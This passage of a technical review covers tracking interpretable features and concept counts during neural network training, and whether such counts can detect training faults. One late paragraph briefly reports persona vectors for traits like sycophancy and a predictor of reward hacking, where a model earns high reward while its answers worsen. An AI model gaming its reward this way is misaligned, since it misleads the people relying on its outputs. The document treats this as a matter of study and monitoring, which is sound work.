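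BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, changed in a similar way. Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features for agreement in each of several languages and counted how many were shared between languages. The overlap was clearly higher after 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, although accuracy was similar. It increased most among languages written in Latin script. Much of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from punctuation features.

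These results show new features appearing without a matching rise in accuracy on one test, where accuracy had little room left to improve. The loss on ordinary text may well have kept falling, and the new features could have tracked that fall, but Bayazit and colleagues did not compare the two. They also used gradients to estimate the effects of removing features, and they acknowledge that such estimates don't strictly prove causation.

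### When the outputs lag behind the features

Early in training, accuracy can also stay low even though the model already represents the information it needs. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trace this to the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's last activation vector $h$ into a score for each token. Token $v$ has a row $w_v$ in the matrix, and its score is $h \cdot w_v$. The rows start out random and must be learned. If $h$ already separates singular from plural subjects but the rows for "is" and "are" do not yet point in suitable directions, the model will choose the wrong verb.

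To test this, He and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number directly from $h$. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, the classifier was almost always right, while the model's choice between two verb forms was no better than guessing. A feature count could therefore rise before accuracy simply because the last matrix did not yet turn the information in $h$ into correct predictions.

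They followed the matrix by fitting a crosscoder to its rows at 32 checkpoints, which requires only the saved weights and no text. Each feature represents a group of tokens whose rows change together. In three sizes of Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training, around when Ge and colleagues' features began to form. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all these models belong to the same family. In OLMo-2-7B, which is from a different family, the largest change came after 1% to 3% of the main training phase, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

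He and colleagues also counted named concepts in the matrix, the closest equivalent here to a count of unique detectors. They took 35 word categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals, and trained a classifier to recognise each category from the matrix's rows in Pythia-160M. They counted a category once the classifier's accuracy had stayed at or above 55%, and at least five percentage points above its starting value, for three checkpoints in a row. All 35 categories qualified by step 1,000. According to Stecher and colleagues' figures, the model's loss fell by more than 2 nats after the count reached its maximum. The count stopped rising partly because there were only 35 categories and the cut-off was low compared with the finished model's median accuracy of 87%.

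The same researchers tested whether the timing of these features affects how good the model becomes. They trained small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix.

| Learning rate of the matrix | Step at which the median feature peaked | Early loss compared with the normal rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of normal | 128 | 0.88 higher |
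| Normal | 64 | – |
| Four times normal | 32 | 1.20 lower |

At the end of training, the losses of these models were within 0.06 nats of each other. Features that appear early can coincide with a large early advantage but make almost no difference to the final loss. He and colleagues trained each model only once. The matrix also holds about 42% of the parameters in models this small, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

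### Whether the number of features means anything

The five studies with detailed results used quite different dictionaries, as researchers call the set of features that an autoencoder or crosscoder learns.

| Study | Checkpoints | Features in a dictionary | What the researchers counted or dated | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaba and colleagues | 6 | 32,768 | shares by language and abstraction | neither loss nor accuracy |
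| Stecher and colleagues | 7 | 49,152 for Pythia-160M | births, deaths and long-lived features | loss |
| Ge and colleagues | 32 | 6,144 to 98,304 | when features form | loss and three tasks |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 2 or 3 at a time | 16,384 | features important for grammar | accuracy |
| He and colleagues | 32 | several sizes | changes in the output matrix, word categories | accuracy, and loss in small models |

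Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, whereas conv5 of a standard AlexNet always has 256 units. If half of the features are interpretable, a dictionary of 32,768 features gives a count of 16,384 and one of 98,304 gives 49,152 for the same language model. Larger dictionaries may also split a broad feature into several narrow ones. The number of unique detectors levelled off when Zhou and colleagues widened conv5, but Paulo and Belrose found no comparable convergence, and the overlap between their autoencoders fell as the dictionaries grew.

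Other settings can limit the count regardless of what the model has learned. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive if it is active on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens, which excludes features for uncommon words. Their autoencoders allow 32 active features per token, so at most 32 / 0.005 = 6,400 features can be alive at once, about 13% of the dictionary for Pythia-160M.

When features are scored automatically, the count also depends on the cut-off score. Paulo and Belrose had a language model explain each feature, then measured how well the explanation distinguished 100 texts that activate the feature from 100 that do not. A quarter of the features scored above 0.80 and three quarters scored above 0.62, so lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.62 would triple the number of features counted as interpretable. Features that appeared in only one autoencoder often had good explanations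 too, so any single autoencoder probably misses many interpretable features.

The choice of checkpoints can change the result. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted another dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% of the features did.

The timing of large changes is more stable. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to the Pythia models. The reorganisation of the output matrix fell in the same period in 20 of them and in the adjacent period in the other. A date that is consistent across many dictionaries is better evidence about the model than a feature count from one. For counts, researchers could train several autoencoders with different starting weights at each checkpoint and treat a change as real only if it exceeded the spread between them.

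### Models with built-in concepts

Another approach is to fix the concepts before training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe language models built this way at the company Guide Labs, so these are a developer's results for its own product. A concept module replaces the model's last activation vector with a sum of three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

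The first part, $\hat{k}$, combines the vectors of named concepts from a library of more than 33,000. An automatic annotator uses the same library to label the training text. The second part, $\hat{u}$, combines unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output matrix is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

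Because the number of named concepts is the same at every checkpoint, Madsen and colleagues used four measures of how well the module works instead of counting concepts. They compared these measures across models trained separately with different amounts of computation, then followed them through the training of Steerling-8B, their largest model.

| Measure | Across models, with more computation | During the training of Steerling-8B |
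|---|---|---|
| Concept loss: errors in predicting which concepts a passage contains | falls | drops early, then rises slightly |
| Independence loss: overlap between named and unnamed concepts | falls | stays low, then rises sharply in the final third |
| Concept contribution: share of token scores that comes from concepts | rises | dips, then climbs from 0.62 to 0.85 |
| Concept alignment: how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name, rated from 1 to 5 | rises | peaks near 4 in the first third, then falls back |

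Across models, all four measures and the validation loss improved with computation. This supports a link between the measures and the loss across networks, at least for models trained to use the concepts. The alignment measure is the most informative of the four because the training objective does not reward it directly. However, its ratings come from a language model, so they also depend on that model.

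The smallest models may make the improvement with size look steeper than it otherwise would. The concept module accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues note that the smallest models therefore use their parameters inefficiently, which makes their losses too high. This inefficiency may also make their concept measures worse.

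The link did not hold within the Steerling-8B run. Validation loss fell during the first half and then stayed level, but two of the four measures ended worse than they had been earlier, and a third slipped from its peak. Among general tests, scores on MMLU and WinoGrande peaked around the midpoint and then declined, while scores on HellaSwag and PIQA stayed near their highest values. Depending on the measures chosen, someone could conclude from this run that concepts and capability rise together, fall together or are unrelated.

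Madsen and colleagues attribute the late problems mainly to their training schedule. Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens, and the schedule gradually raised the hidden share to about 80%. Over the same period, the model also had to rely more on its own predictions of which concepts were present and less on the correct labels. These changes could explain why alignment peaked in the first third of the large run but improved with more training tokens across the small models, which had a random share of their tokens hidden throughout.

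Predictions from the small models came close to Steerling-8B's final values for three of the four measures. The fourth, the independence loss, was 1.55. A formula based on total computation predicted 2.16, so the model did better than expected. A formula that treated model size and training tokens separately fitted the small models more closely but predicted 0.62, so by this formula the model did worse than expected.

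A model may not be able to use every concept in a large library. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the pretrained Steerling-8B by adding the vectors of randomly chosen concepts to its activations. Steering worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active in the concept module, however strongly the researchers added them.

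## Using the count to find faults in a training run

Khan and colleagues designed Concept-Monitor partly for debugging. They want its concept measures to appear beside loss and accuracy in an interface like TensorBoard, which plots a run's measurements during training. They write that if the variety of concepts begins to fall, "it indicates issues in the training". They hope that engineers who see this can prevent a catastrophic failure.

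Loss and accuracy are easy to record, and engineers will be watching them anyway. The count is worth adding only if it shows some faults earlier than loss and accuracy do, or some that they don't show at all. Explaining a fault that accuracy has already exposed would also be useful, though less so.

Some training faults don't show up in the usual measures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes four kinds of fault that left loss, reward and benchmark scores looking normal, including incorrect gradients in a widely used open-source library. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 61 problems while checking how three software frameworks train five language models. In 32 of these, training continued with no error message and a falling loss.

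For image classifiers, the count could help most when the training and validation images share a flaw. Suppose every kitchen photograph in both sets carries the same website's watermark. A network that detects the watermark will recognise kitchens in both sets, so validation accuracy can't reveal the shortcut, but a unit that matches "watermark" could. Khan and colleagues similarly propose anchors for undesirable concepts, such as ones that represent bias, so that researchers can see whether units move towards them. They don't try this on a network with a known bias, and it would work only if someone had thought to put the concept on the list.

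### A failed run and an adversarially trained network

Khan and colleagues tested the proposal on one run that had clearly failed, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 as before but with a fixed high learning rate. The units stayed close together in the space of meanings. Accuracy ended at 3% and anchor distance at 0.47, compared with 47.5% and 0.38 in the ordinary run.

Accuracy revealed this fault much more clearly than the anchor distance did. In repeated ordinary runs, accuracy averages 47.48% and varies by 0.13 points, while the anchor distance averages 0.39 and varies by 0.007. The failed run's accuracy differed from the ordinary average by about 340 times the usual variation, and its anchor distance by about 11 times. Khan and colleagues don't examine which measure became abnormal first.

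The failed run also didn't show the warning sign they describe, a fall in the variety of its concepts. The variety levelled off when it should have increased. An alarm triggered only by a fall would have missed this, so monitoring requires an estimate of how much variety to expect at each stage. The VGG16 that Park and colleagues trained with too high a learning rate fits the description better, since its units lost most of their variety within one epoch. But that loss would have been a useful warning only if accuracy had not already collapsed.

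The comparison with adversarial training is more informative. An adversarial attack slightly changes an image so that a network misclassifies it, and adversarial training defends against this by training the network on attacked images. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows results after 40 epochs for the two CIFAR-10 networks whose concepts diverged after epoch 5. The unit counts are for layer 4.

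| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 94.29% | 83.42% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | close to 0% | 50.00% |
| Colour units | 2 | 30 |
| Dog units | 15 | 1 |
| Car units | 11 | 3 |
| Cat units | 10 | 3 |

The adversarially trained copy is 11 points less accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the drop, but the unit categories suggest a reason: this copy had more colour units but fewer units for objects, scenes and parts. Objects often differ in fine detail, which small attacks easily disturb, while colours survive them better. A network trained to withstand attacks would therefore rely more on colour, which is a poor way to tell cats from dogs on its own. A total count would partly hide this change, because the extra colour units would offset some of the losses in the other categories.

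Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern in several trained networks. They think the loss of higher-level concepts may be a significant cause of the lower accuracy, but they did not test this by changing the units. Nothing had gone wrong in this run, since the network had learned to resist attacks as its designers intended. An alarm based on colour units would still have reported a fault.

### Progress measures for grokking

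The best precedent for an early internal signal comes from a small network that learned arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, in which a network quickly fits its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improves. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

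Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number by sines and cosines and combines them so that the score for a possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$ is approximately a weighted sum of five waves:

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\Bigl(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\Bigr), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. At other answers, the cosines are out of step and largely cancel. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies except these five lowered it.

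The researchers used these frequencies to define two progress measures, which they calculated for the earlier stages of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's scores, to test how well the general method already worked on its own. For the excluded loss, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, to test how well the network could still do from memory.

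| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses barely moved while the network developed the method it later used. An engineer who looked only at those losses might have judged the run a failure and stopped it.

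But nobody could have used these two measures during that run, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues write that the measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they have no general way to predict when the sudden improvement, called grokking, will come. A Bau Lab course page states that tracking the circuits could predict grokking 2,000 epochs early, a claim the paper does not make. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies similar techniques to other mathematical operations and notes that Fourier transforms, which split scores into waves, are specific to modular addition.

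A concept count avoids one of these problems, because its list of concepts exists before training begins. But the progress measures were convincing because Nanda and colleagues knew that their network computed its answers with the five frequencies, whereas an IoU shows only that a unit's activations overlap with a label. A closer equivalent for a scene classifier would be to ablate the object detectors at each checkpoint and measure how much accuracy depends on them.

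Much simpler measures also changed early. The sum of the network's squared weights fell throughout circuit formation, and anyone can calculate it without understanding the network. It shows that something is changing while the losses stay flat, though not what the network is learning. A concept measure should therefore have to outperform simple internal statistics as well as loss and accuracy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar cases in language models. In one, a model developed attention patterns that follow sentence grammar before its accuracy on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the patterns delayed the improvement. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers first study the finished mechanism and then look for it in saved checkpoints.

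### Faults planted in self-supervised runs

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, came closer to a real test by deliberately damaging training runs. The runs used DINO, a method that trains a network without labels by making it match the outputs of a second copy of itself, the teacher. Yang's signal compares two quantities. The first is the variance of the network's output vectors $z$ along the direction in which they vary most, $\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))$. The second is the precision $\beta$, the inverse of the variance within ten clusters that a separate model fits to the same vectors. The signal is

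$$\frac{\beta}{\beta_c} = \beta\,\lambda_{\max}(\mathrm{Cov}(z))$$

so it is high when the clusters are narrow compared with the overall spread. It needs no labels and names no concepts. Yang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs and recorded when the logarithm of the signal had moved 0.5 away from its value in a healthy run, and when cluster accuracy had moved by 5%.

| Change to the run | Signal departs | Cluster accuracy departs | Final cluster accuracy |
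|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | about 55% |
| One safeguard against collapse removed | epoch 2 | epoch 10 | about 25% |
| 32 images per batch instead of 256 | epoch 2 | epoch 10 | about 70% |

In both altered runs, the signal diverged from the healthy run about eight epochs before cluster accuracy did. But the run with smaller batches ended up better than the healthy one, so stopping every run whose signal diverged would have discarded the best of the three. Two other changes caused collapse from the start, which left no time for an early warning.

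Yang chose both thresholds after seeing the results and did only one run of each kind, and notes that repeated runs are needed to establish how often the signal would give a false alarm. A second experiment shows why false alarms are a concern. Yang reduced the batch size of a partly trained network, and after 25 batches the signal was 6.98, compared with 6.48 in the healthy continuation. But the healthy network's signal had apparently risen from 6.22 to 6.48 over those batches, about half the difference that counts as a warning.

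In the same experiment, making the teacher an exact copy of the network at every step moved the signal by 1.9 within one batch. Yang considers the signal clearer than the training loss, which became hard to interpret. But the loss was swinging between 6.93 and 0.16, so an engineer watching it would also have known that something was wrong.

### What monitoring has caught in recent training runs

Teams that train large models already watch for faults, mostly with measures other than concept counts. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a dashboard that records loss, gradient size, invalid numbers and hardware use every 500 steps. It also tracks the quality of the model's program code and its predictions on general text, but no concept measures. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), which describes a European language model, reports that falling benchmark scores usually pointed to problems in the training data and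 seldom recovered. Scores on saved checkpoints thus already give early warning, and a concept count would have to reveal faults sooner to improve on them.

*No Second Run* (2026), an account by SII and Xinxu AI of how they trained a language model with 30 billion parameters, gives the clearest case of an internal measure exposing a hidden problem. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token to only a few of its many subnetworks. A layer is unbalanced if some subnetworks receive far too many tokens. In the second of two pilot runs, layers 15 and 18 became badly unbalanced while the average imbalance over all layers stayed in its usual range. AI agents found the discrepancy by searching the training records. The team traced one such anomaly to a change in the training software that interacted with the optimiser's settings, and resolved five problems of various kinds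 in about a month.

This supports looking inside a network and breaking an average into its parts, but the statistic counts tokens rather than concepts. Average benchmark scores after the same amount of training rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 56.83 in the main run, but the team had also changed the data and other settings, so the benefit is hard to isolate.

One method for language models does use named concepts. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. During fine-tuning, movement along such a direction correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour, including unintended ones. Researchers could also use the vectors before fine-tuning to flag data that would induce a trait. The method tracks a few traits chosen because they are unwanted, so it is closer to Khan and colleagues'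 undesirable anchors than to a count of everything a network represents.

The survey also describes a predictor of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. The predictor uses training measurements, such as the variety of the model's outputs, and scored 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These measurements aren't concept counts either.

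### A procedure with an expected band

An engineer who wants to try the count needs to know what it looks like when training goes well. That requires several reference runs with the same architecture, data and settings but different random starting weights. Every run needs the same checkpoints and scoring settings. At each checkpoint $t$, the engineer calculates the mean count $\bar n_{c,t}$ and the standard deviation $s_{c,t}$ for each category $c$. If the counts are roughly normally distributed, a further healthy run should fall inside the following band about 95% of the time:

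$$\bar n_{c,t} \;\pm\; \tau_{R-1}\, s_{c,t}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of reference runs, and $\tau_{R-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only a few runs. The band extends 5.0 standard deviations to each side with three reference runs, 3.0 with five, 2.4 with ten and 2.1 with twenty.

Khan and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50, 544.4 ± 41.0 interpretable units, show why a baseline needs more than a few runs. If the 41.0 is a standard deviation over three runs, the 95% prediction interval for a new run is about 340 to 748. That range includes the 361 units they found when they trained the network with their diversity term, so a check against it would miss the loss of a third of the units. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the range would start at 447 and the check would detect the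 loss.

The alarm also needs a rule that ignores brief fluctuations. *K2-V2* (2025) describes one for the loss of a large language model. The system reports a spike only if the loss stayed above a lower threshold throughout the most recent steps and exceeded a higher one at least once. It can then restart training from the last stable checkpoint. An equivalent rule for counts would raise an alarm when a category's count is more than 2.4 standard deviations away on the same side of its mean at two successive checkpoints, and more than 4 away at one or both of them.

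The following numbers are invented for an example with ten reference runs. After epoch 4 of the monitored run, a fault makes the software crop photographs so tightly that few whole objects remain visible. Each cell gives the monitored run's count or accuracy, with the expected band in brackets.

| Epoch (invented) | Accuracy (%) | Object units | Texture units | All units with a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
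| 4 | 38 (36–40) | 41 (30–50) | 59 (50–70) | 129 (115–145) |
| 6 | 42 (40–44) | 39 (42–62) | 68 (46–66) | 134 (120–150) |
| 8 | 43 (42–46) | 36 (50–70) | 74 (43–63) | 137 (125–155) |
| 10 | 42 (44–48) | 33 (54–74) | 79 (41–61) | 139 (128–158) |
| 12 | 42 (45–49) | 31 (56–76) | 81 (40–60) | 139 (129–159) |

The counts of object and texture units leave their bands at epoch 6 and set off the alarm at epoch 8. Under the same rule, accuracy leaves its band at epoch 10 and sets off its alarm at epoch 12, so the counts give a warning four epochs earlier. Comparing the first unusual count with the confirmed fall in accuracy would overstate this lead by two epochs. The total count never leaves its band. The example was built to favour the count, and no published experiment has shown a real run that behaves like this.

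An alarm does not identify the cause. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that similar changes can have different causes, and that a fault in one component may show up only in another. After an alarm, the engineer could first score the checkpoint again with the other half of the probe images to rule out noise, then look at the photographs that activate the changed units. In the invented example, these photographs might lead the engineer to inspect the cropping. The engineer should then check the data and software directly.

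Wen and colleagues' system relies on such checks from the start. For example, it compares the tokens that reach the model with a correct version, and the loaded weights with the original file. Such checks can find a fault before it affects any units, so they are a stronger alternative to the count than validation accuracy is.

The need for reference runs may be the largest obstacle. They are practical for a ResNet-18 on a small dataset, but a full run of the model in *No Second Run* takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and the paper reports that most projects can do only one. For such models, an engineer could build the bands from smaller models or from runs that cover only the beginning of training, but would then have to show that the bands still apply to the full run.

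### False alarms and missed faults

A healthy run with six categories and twenty checkpoints is checked against 95% bands 120 times, and will fall outside them about six times on average. Raising an alarm only after two successive departures on the same side would reduce this to about 0.14 alarms per run if checkpoints were independent, but a run that is ahead at one checkpoint is usually still ahead at the next. The engineer can estimate the real rate by leaving out each reference run in turn, building the bands from the others, and counting the alarms in the run left out.

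Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 runs have a fault that doesn't show up in validation accuracy, and that an alarm based on the count catches 80% of these faults but also goes off in 10% of healthy runs. There would be about 4 correct alarms and 9 or 10 false ones.

Legitimate changes to a recipe also cause false alarms. For example, batch normalisation and fine-tuning on retinal photographs each lowered some counts in networks that were learning normally. A band from one recipe is therefore of little use for another. Some measures of single units, such as class selectivity, normally peak early and then fall, so a decrease means little without a band.

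The count also cannot reveal a fault that was present in the reference runs, because the band would then include the faulty result. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the code under test never produce its own reference. The count will miss faults in a layer that nobody scores, in concepts that the probe set lacks, and in software that runs after training, such as a program that exports the wrong weights.

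An internal measure may also look normal in a run that fails to generalise. Yang trained 15 small transformers on modular addition, 12 with weight decay, which gradually shrinks a network's weights, and three without it. The label-free signal $\beta/\beta_c$ passed its critical value of 1 within the first 60 steps in every run. The twelve networks with weight decay later learned to generalise. The other three had not done so after 50,000 steps, although their signal ended higher than that of any successful group.

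### The danger of training on the measure

The count becomes less useful as a warning if engineers start rewarding high counts. The ResNet-50 that Khan and colleagues trained with their diversity term had a lower count, but a dashboard showing only the anchor distance would have made it look healthier. After such training, a normal anchor distance may mean only that the diversity term worked.

Even without changing the loss function, an engineer who tries twenty learning rates and keeps the run with the most detectors is selecting for a high count, including any errors that raise it. Some of the extra detectors will be units that barely passed the cut-off by chance. *No Second Run* describes a similar risk with benchmark scores, which a team can raise by adding fine-tuning data too early, reducing what the model could learn later.

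One precaution is to keep a second probe set and a different scorer that are not used to choose settings. If the count rises on the first probe set but not on the second, the improvement is probably specific to the measure.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether the count helps detect faults, researchers would have to plant known faults in many runs and test whether the count and accuracy together predict them better than accuracy alone. Wen and colleagues do something similar on a small scale. Where a check's tolerance might hide a fault, they insert that fault into a copy of the input and accept the check only if it catches the fault. *Training Dynamics of Neural Software Defect Predictors under Coupled Data-Quality Issues* (2026) proposes a similar study that would record errors, gradients and weights at every epoch in networks that learn from flawed data, but would not measure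 concepts.

An experiment on small image classifiers could use ten kinds of fault, such as wrong labels, missing colours, overly tight crops, duplicated images and a badly chosen learning rate. Three levels of severity per fault and ten random starts per level would give 300 faulty runs. These would be compared with 100 healthy runs, some of which should include harmless changes to the training recipe to test whether the count can be used to tell faults from harmless changes. If 5% of the healthy runs set off an alarm, the standard error of that rate would be about 2 percentage points.

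Scoring should not be a serious obstacle. Twenty checkpoints per run would give 8,000 to score. At the speed CLIP-Dissect reached on a ResNet-50, one machine would need at most 533 hours, or about 22 days.

The researchers would then fit two predictors of whether a run contains a harmful fault. The first would use only the loss, validation accuracy and easily computed statistics, such as gradient and weight sizes, recorded up to a given epoch. The second would add the counts by category. The researchers would test both predictors on runs not used for fitting, including runs with kinds of fault absent from the fitting data. The count would pass the test if the second predictor found more faults at the same false-alarm rate, or found them sooner.

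Harm should be defined without the validation set, since some faults affect that set too. It could be defined as a drop in accuracy on separate test images that never pass through the faulty software. This definition would also exclude changes like Yang's smaller batches, which altered the run but improved the result.

A last stage could test whether an earlier warning improves final accuracy. The researchers would make two copies of the run at the checkpoint where the count indicates a fault. They would repair the fault immediately in one copy, and in the other only after accuracy also indicated a fault. The difference in final accuracy would measure the benefit of the earlier warning. Barez and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same data later did not, so the earliest warnings may be the most useful. A count of object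 detectors might not provide warnings that early, because Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet had hardly any object detectors in its first epoch.
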